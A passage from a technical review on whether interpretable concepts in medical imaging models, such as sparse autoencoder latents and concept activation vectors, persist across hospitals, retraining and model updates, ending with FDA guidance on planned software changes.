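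For each latent, they tested whether patients with higher activations were more likely to develop particular diseases one to four years later. They found 4,463 strong associations in the original group, about half of them from CT scans, and checked how many were also present elsewhere:

| Group | Patients | Associations that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Same site, held out | 3,667 | 69.3% |
| First external site | 17,224 | 74.3% |
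| Second external site, in another state | about 6,100 | 54.7% |

The first external site probably had a higher percentage than the held-out group because it had more patients, which makes a real association easier to detect. The second external site also had more patients than the held-out group, so sample size does not explain its lower percentage. Differences in patients, scanners or how diagnoses were recorded could all contribute. The developers also left laboratory results out of the analysis there, so the percentages do not cover quite the same associations.

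These results combine CT scans with other kinds of data, so they do not give a success rate for imaging concepts alone. They also test something different from the Gleason study. A latent thought to represent an enlarged spleen might predict liver disease at every site whether it responds to the spleen or to something else that sick patients have in common. A latent could also identify enlarged spleens perfectly but lose its association with liver disease at a hospital that records diagnoses differently.

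In mammography, *Mammo-SAE* (2025) describes latents related to breast masses and suspicious calcium deposits, but its experiments use a single dataset of about 5,000 patients. *LUMINA* (2026) covers scanners from several manufacturers and reports that adjusting the images to reduce differences between scanners improved performance on several tasks, but it does not measure the concepts inside the models. No published study appears to have followed a mammography model's latents from one hospital to another.

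The closest retinal evidence concerns hand-designed measurements. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) measures the blood vessels in a series of rings, and these measurements remained partly useful when the researchers moved from one public dataset to another. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the datasets record cameras and patient characteristics inconsistently. The measurements also have fixed definitions, so they avoid the main uncertainty about latents, whose meaning people have to infer from examples.

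Some medical classifiers avoid that inference by first predicting a list of named concepts and then basing the diagnosis only on those. The model may still fail to recognize these concepts elsewhere. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that correcting the concepts by hand does not consistently help on images from new sources, and calls shifts in the concepts themselves a critical concern that earlier work had not adequately explored.

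Accuracy, meaning and dependence are worth measuring separately because one can fall while the others hold steady. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies a fixed model and dictionary to hospital records of patients from later years. The model predicted deaths as well as before, with an AUC of 0.864 compared with 0.861, and the score for the clinical plausibility of its explanations stayed at 0.756. But the score for how faithfully those explanations reflected the model's predictions fell about 13%, from 0.149 to 0.130. Both sets of patients came from the same institution, so a move to another hospital could have a larger effect.

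## Do imaging concepts survive retraining of the model?

The hospital comparisons used different images with the same network, but developers also change the network. They may add scans from new hospitals to the training data or retrain from scratch with a better method. The new version can be as accurate as the old one even if a latent that radiologists had named has disappeared or now responds to something else. Two studies of medical SAEs compare different versions of a network, but neither includes the repeated training runs needed to interpret the differences.

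### Four brain MRI models

*Med-SegLens* trained four networks of the same design, SegFormer, each on a different set of brain scans. Three sets show glioma, one each from adults, children and patients from sub-Saharan Africa, and the fourth shows healthy brains. It then trained a separate BatchTopK SAE on the middle layer of each network.

To count shared latents, they used the stricter matching rule, which compares both encoders and decoders, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. The table gives the percentage of latents that each pair of dictionaries shared.

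| Training set | Scans | Adult glioma | Childhood glioma | Sub-Saharan glioma | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult glioma | 1,251 | – | 58.9% | 43.2% | 36.1% |
| Childhood glioma | 99 | 58.9% | – | 33.9% | 28.9% |
| Sub-Saharan glioma | 60 | 43.2% | 33.9% | – | 19.2% |
| Healthy | 576 | 36.1% | 28.9% | 19.2% | – |

The researchers conclude that the networks have a stable core of shared features and other features specific to each group of patients. They attribute the high overlap between adults and children to similar anatomy and disease, and the lower overlap with the sub-Saharan group to differences in scanners and image quality.

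These explanations are plausible, but the groups differ in other ways. The sub-Saharan set has less than a twentieth as many scans as the adult set, and dictionaries trained on less data tend to have less reproducible latents. The healthy-brain network also learned a different task, outlining eight brain structures instead of three parts of a tumour. The researchers report more overlap among the glioma groups than between glioma and healthy brains, but the childhood and sub-Saharan glioma networks share fewer latents (33.9%) than the adult glioma and healthy-brain networks (36.1%).

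The table may contain little information about which groups resemble one another, because one number per network is enough to reproduce it. If the numbers are 0.87 for adult glioma, 0.68 for childhood glioma, 0.49 for sub-Saharan glioma and 0.41 for healthy brains, multiplying any two gives the published overlap for that pair to within about one percentage point. This pattern would arise if every network learned features from the same pool, but some learned more of it than others. The percentages can therefore be explained without real differences between the groups, but the fit does not rule out such differences, because four adjustable numbers can often fit six percentages fairly well.

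### How much would two networks for the same patients share?

The most useful comparison would be between two networks trained on the same adult scans with different seeds, but neither the main paper nor its appendices report one. If two such networks shared 60% of their latents, the 58.9% overlap between adults and children would mean the change of patients made almost no difference. If they shared 90%, the change of patients would have eliminated about a third of the latents that normally survive retraining.

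Results from language models can't fill this gap, because the published overlaps vary so widely.

Each group of patients also needs its own baseline, because training on 60 scans probably gives less reproducible results than training on 1,251. If all the networks do learn from one common pool, the expected overlap between two networks for the same group is the square of that group's number:

| Training set | Fitted number | Expected overlap between two networks for this group |
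|---|---|---|
| Adult glioma | 0.87 | 76% |
| Childhood glioma | 0.68 | 46% |
| Sub-Saharan glioma | 0.49 | 24% |
| Healthy | 0.41 | 17% |

Repeating the training would test these predictions. For example, if two networks trained on healthy brains shared 70% of their latents instead of 17%, they would have learned features that the glioma networks lack. Training adult networks on random samples of 60 scans would show how much of the low sub-Saharan overlap comes from the small number of scans.

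*Med-SegLens* reports a "stability" score of 100%. The score measures whether each latent kept the same partner when the researchers repeatedly matched random subsets of the existing dictionaries. They did not retrain any networks or dictionaries for this test, so the score does not measure whether concepts survive retraining.

The researchers also do not report whether the four networks began from the same pretrained weights. Without a common starting point, the angles between their directions would be meaningless, and similarities above 0.8 would be very rare. The many matches therefore suggest that the networks shared one.

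In that case, some of the shared latents may have come from pretraining rather than from training on brain scans. Developers often start SegFormer from weights trained on everyday photographs, and those weights already encode features for edges and textures. Fitting a dictionary to the network before any medical training would show how many of the shared latents were already there.

Unused latents could also inflate the overlap. If two dictionaries started from the same random weights, a latent that never fired in either would probably keep its original direction in both and count as shared. The researchers do not report the dictionaries' random seeds or whether they excluded unused latents.

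### Swapping latents between dictionaries

To test whether shared latents do the same job, the researchers swapped them between dictionaries. They took an activation $\mathbf{h}$ from one network and encoded it with both the adult and the childhood dictionary. They then replaced some of the adult latents' values with those of their childhood partners:

$$\tilde z_i = \begin{cases} z_i^{\text{child}} & \text{if latent } i \text{ is swapped} \\ z_i^{\text{adult}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

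The adult decoder turned the result back into an activation, which passed through the rest of the network. Shared latents stayed active in the same parts of the brain after being swapped, while swapping the others produced scattered activity or none. The researchers describe this as causal evidence that the shared latents are transferable mechanisms.

The test is weaker than it sounds, because both dictionaries encode the same activation. The matching rule selected latents with similar encoder rows, which give similar values for the same input. If activations were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between two latents' values before thresholding would equal the cosine of their encoder rows, which is at least 0.8 for every shared pair. The result therefore mostly confirms that the matching worked. A better test would run the same scan through both networks, encode each network's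 activation with its own dictionary, and check whether the matched latents fire in the same places.

An experiment on the adult network is more informative about which features survive. When the researchers changed the strength of latents shared by every pair of dictionaries, the tumour outlines changed no more than when they changed random latents. Changing latents specific to the adult dictionary altered the outlines a lot on adult scans and less on scans from the other two glioma groups.

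Most of the latents common to all four dictionaries represented background, normal anatomy and boundaries, partly because one of the four networks was trained only on healthy brains and was therefore unlikely to learn tumour features. In GPT-2, stable latents mattered more to the output than unstable ones, but here the most widely shared latents mattered little for the diagnosis. A high overlap between two imaging models could therefore consist largely of features that doctors don't need to track.

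The researchers also showed that some failures on new patients can be reduced without retraining. When they applied the adult network to children's scans, it marked far too much tissue as edema, the swelling around a tumour. Reducing the activations of its edema latents raised the Dice score for edema, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 39.4% to 74.2%. These latents evidently still controlled the edema output in children. But the researchers tried a wide range of strengths and scored the results against the correct outlines, which a hospital would not have for new patients. They also did not compare the method with simply lowering the network's own score for edema, which might correct the same mistake.

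### One dictionary for two versions of a mammography model

Developers often update a model by continuing to train it from its existing weights. The axes of the activation space then keep some relation to the old ones, so a dictionary trained on the old model may still work. *Mammo-SAE*, by Nakka, tests this with Mammo-CLIP, a model pretrained on mammograms and their written reports. It compares the pretrained version with versions fine-tuned to detect breast masses or suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits that can indicate cancer).

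Nakka trained one SAE with 16,384 latents on the model version fine-tuned for calcifications and used it for all the other versions. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the AUC by less than 2% for both findings, in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Nakka concludes that the SAE generalizes well.

The small loss shows that the reconstructions keep the information needed for these two predictions. But Mammo-CLIP makes each prediction with a single linear layer, which uses only one direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The reconstruction could be poor in the other 2,047 without changing the AUC. In several cases, keeping only about ten latents per class restored nearly all of the AUC, so the test provides little evidence about the thousands of others.

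The result also doesn't show that individual latents kept their meanings, because the same dictionary can reconstruct an old and a new activation with different latents. To check what the latents responded to, Nakka took the ten most active on images with each finding and compared where they fired with boxes marking the finding. The localization score in the table is the average precision for these ten latents, where 1 would be perfect.

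| Finding | Version of the model | AUC with the SAE | Mean localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | Pretrained | 0.933 | 0.03 |
| Suspicious calcification | Fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.11 |
| Mass | Pretrained | 0.763 | 0.03 |
| Mass | Fine-tuned | 0.855 | 0.17 |

The pretrained model had an AUC of 0.933 for calcifications, even though its most active latents hardly ever located them. The AUC can therefore be high even when the latents that appear to represent a finding do not represent it.

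Latent 13867 became the strongest signal for calcifications after fine-tuning. Latent 15699 responded to an irrelevant background region and was active both before and after fine-tuning, whether or not calcifications were present. As in the brain scans, a background feature survived while the feature of medical interest changed.

It is less clear what happened to the calcification feature. Fine-tuning may have strengthened it, or the pretrained model may have represented calcifications equally clearly in another direction. A dictionary trained only on the fine-tuned model could miss that direction. Training a second dictionary on the pretrained model would help distinguish these possibilities, as long as each model also had a repeat dictionary trained with a different seed.

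### Refitting a labelled concept

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) avoid the need to match latents, because people define the concept with labelled images. After retraining, a developer can fit a new CAV to the same images and test whether it identifies the concept in other images. This works even if the new network started from different random weights. But a CAV's direction can vary even when the network does not change, so researchers need to know how much it varies without retraining.

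Some of the variation comes from the comparison images, which researchers usually choose at random. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. It confirms this on photographs, text and tables, and on models that combine images with text.

The simplest kind of CAV shows why. It is the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the random ones. If the concept images stay the same, only the second average varies between runs, and its variance is $T/N$, where $T$ is the total variance of the random images' activations. If $L$ is the length the CAV would have without this noise, the cosine similarity between CAVs from two runs is about

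$$\frac{1}{1 + T/(NL^2)}$$

For example, if $T$ is 50 times $L^2$, two CAVs have a similarity of about 0.50 with 50 random images, 0.91 with 500 and 0.99 with 5,000.

Researchers often use CAVs to calculate a TCAV score, which measures how often a concept supports a prediction. The score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activation slightly along the CAV would raise the model's score for that class. Adding random images does not always make the TCAV score more stable, because the score depends only on whether each effect is positive or negative. Where the effect is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can reverse its sign. If 20% of the images are like this and reverse together, the TCAV score could move between 0.6 and 0.8 however many random images the researchers use. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using more random images to stabilize the CAV, but averaging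 over several runs to stabilize the TCAV score.

The number and choice of concept images matter too. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, fitted CAVs 15 times to each of six networks for everyday photographs, using 80 training images per concept. In the image classifier ResNet50, CAVs with a separate weight for every position in the image had an average similarity between 0.62 and 0.75, depending on the layer. Averaging the activations over all positions before fitting raised this to between 0.87 and 0.97.

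In ResNet50, the less consistent CAVs were better at distinguishing concepts. This is probably because these CAVs have many more weights than there are training images, so many different directions can separate the examples well. A CAV's accuracy is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same direction. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 training images per concept, which could be difficult to collect for rare diseases.

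Medical concepts can also be hard to define with negative examples. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, fitted CAVs to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. With random images as negatives, CAVs for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. CAVs for possible sources of error, such as a ruler in the photograph, were 80% to 90% accurate.

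The improved negatives changed what the CAVs represented. Regular and irregular blood vessels should be opposites, but the CAV for regular vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suggest this happened because both CAVs used the same negative images. When those images contain no visible vessels, both CAVs can also include a general direction for "vessels present". That direction is the parent feature, so the two CAVs overlap in the same way as the split latents for commas and full stops. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither choice of negatives gave meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical concepts.

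These three studies refitted CAVs without retraining the networks, so their results are useful as a baseline for studies that do retrain them. For example, if CAVs from repeated runs on one network have a similarity of 0.65, the same similarity between CAVs from before and after fine-tuning is not evidence that the concept has moved. Research on "stable" medical concept models does not necessarily test retraining, because "stable" can mean something else. In *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* by Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), it means that the concepts stay consistent when noise is added to an image.

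### Equally accurate models can make different predictions

The evidence about how retraining affects predictions is much better. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) drew attention to models that perform equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Changing only the random seed produced image classifiers with substantially different results on stress tests, such as corrupted images. The study also found this problem in two medical imaging models designed for real-world use.

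Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the effect on individual patients. They trained 1,500 classifiers on CT scans, X-rays, breast ultrasounds, eye scans and images of blood cells. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 versions from the same pretrained weights, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer.

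In the main comparison of 1,000 models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model of their group, though they may not have been equally good. On breast ultrasounds, the accuracy of one design varied by up to 16%, but the test set was too small to establish that the differences were real. The version with the highest validation score was often not the one that did best on the test set.

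The share of unstable images, meaning those on which at least one of the 50 versions gave a different answer, ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. This measure counts slight disagreements and near-even splits alike. Two versions chosen at random disagree only 4% of the time if 49 agree and one does not, but 51% of the time if the versions are evenly divided.

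Two training runs of a well-calibrated model are also expected to disagree about as often as each one is wrong. One network design was 83% accurate on X-rays, so it would be expected to disagree with a retrained copy on roughly 17% of images. Larger networks were more stable when they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, switching to a larger network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable images by 12.8 percentage points.

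Lockfisch and colleagues did not examine the features inside these networks, and networks can make the same predictions using different concepts. One network might recognize a collapsed lung from the lung itself, while another relies on the chest drain used to treat it. On the chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, these two networks could agree on the many patients with drains and disagree mainly on the untreated patients.

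*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends comparing models' predictions and also their feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. It also warns that averaging explanations from several models can hide disagreements between them.

### Separating the dictionary, the network and the data

A useful test of retraining would measure how many latents reappear when the dictionary's seed, the network's seed and the training data change. The table shows a possible design, with invented results.

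| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | Latents that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary seed | Seed of the SAE | Network, training data | 80% |
| Network seed | Seeds of the SAE and the network | Training data | 60% |
| New data | Seeds of the SAE and the network, training data | Network design, number of scans | 48% |

Comparing neighbouring rows separates the three effects. Changing only the dictionary's seed loses 20% of the latents. Changing the network's seed as well reduces the share that return from 80% to 60%, a further loss of one-quarter. New data reduces it from 60% to 48%, a further loss of one-fifth. Most of the total 52% loss therefore came from chance in training rather than from the new data. This division is only approximate, because the same latents may be vulnerable to more than one kind of change.

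The new-data comparison needs another control, since a different sample of patients from the same hospital can also produce a different model. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) argues that researchers should treat models trained on such samples as equally possible outcomes of the same process. Developers should therefore also train on a fresh sample from the original hospital. Only a larger change with the new hospital's data than with this fresh sample would be evidence that the hospital itself matters.

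"Network seed" can also refer to several sources of randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* recommends separately controlling the starting weights, the order of the training data and any random changes made during training to prevent overfitting. When a model starts from pretrained weights, the starting weights may differ between runs only in the last layer, as in the study of 1,500 classifiers.

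All the networks should process the same reference images, so that researchers can match latents by when they fire instead of by direction. For a concept with reliable labels, researchers can also fit a CAV to each network. This would help to show whether a missing latent reflects a change in the network or only in the dictionary:

| Latent after retraining | Accuracy of a new CAV | Likely explanation |
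|---|---|---|
| Returns | Unchanged | The concept has survived |
| Missing | Unchanged | The network still represents the concept, but the dictionary divides it differently |
| Missing | Lower | The network represents the concept less clearly |
| Returns | Lower | The latent may never have represented the whole concept |

These explanations are likely but not certain, because a CAV can identify a concept that the network does not use. Researchers could test whether the network still depends on the concept by removing the latent or the CAV's direction from the activations and checking how the predictions change.

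Existing imaging studies cover parts of this design. The Gleason study refitted the dictionary but kept the same foundation model. *Med-SegLens* changed the data, the network and the dictionary together. Lockfisch and colleagues retrained the network but did not fit any dictionaries. No published imaging study appears to have made all three comparisons.

For a small classifier, the full test should be feasible. It would involve training five networks on the original data and five on the new data, with two dictionaries for each network, or 20 dictionaries in total. Repeating the training of a large foundation model would take far more computation. Hospitals that use such a model can usually compare only the versions its developer releases, which may differ in both data and seed.

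### What regulators ask when software changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to plan updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of its review of the device, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each change the plan covers. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary by two lawyers, reports that the guidance also deals with labelling and quality systems. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as stating that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. The FDA's own summary describes the aim as safety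 and effectiveness, and does not mention whether a model's internal concepts or explanations should survive an update, although a manufacturer could include a test of concepts in its plan.
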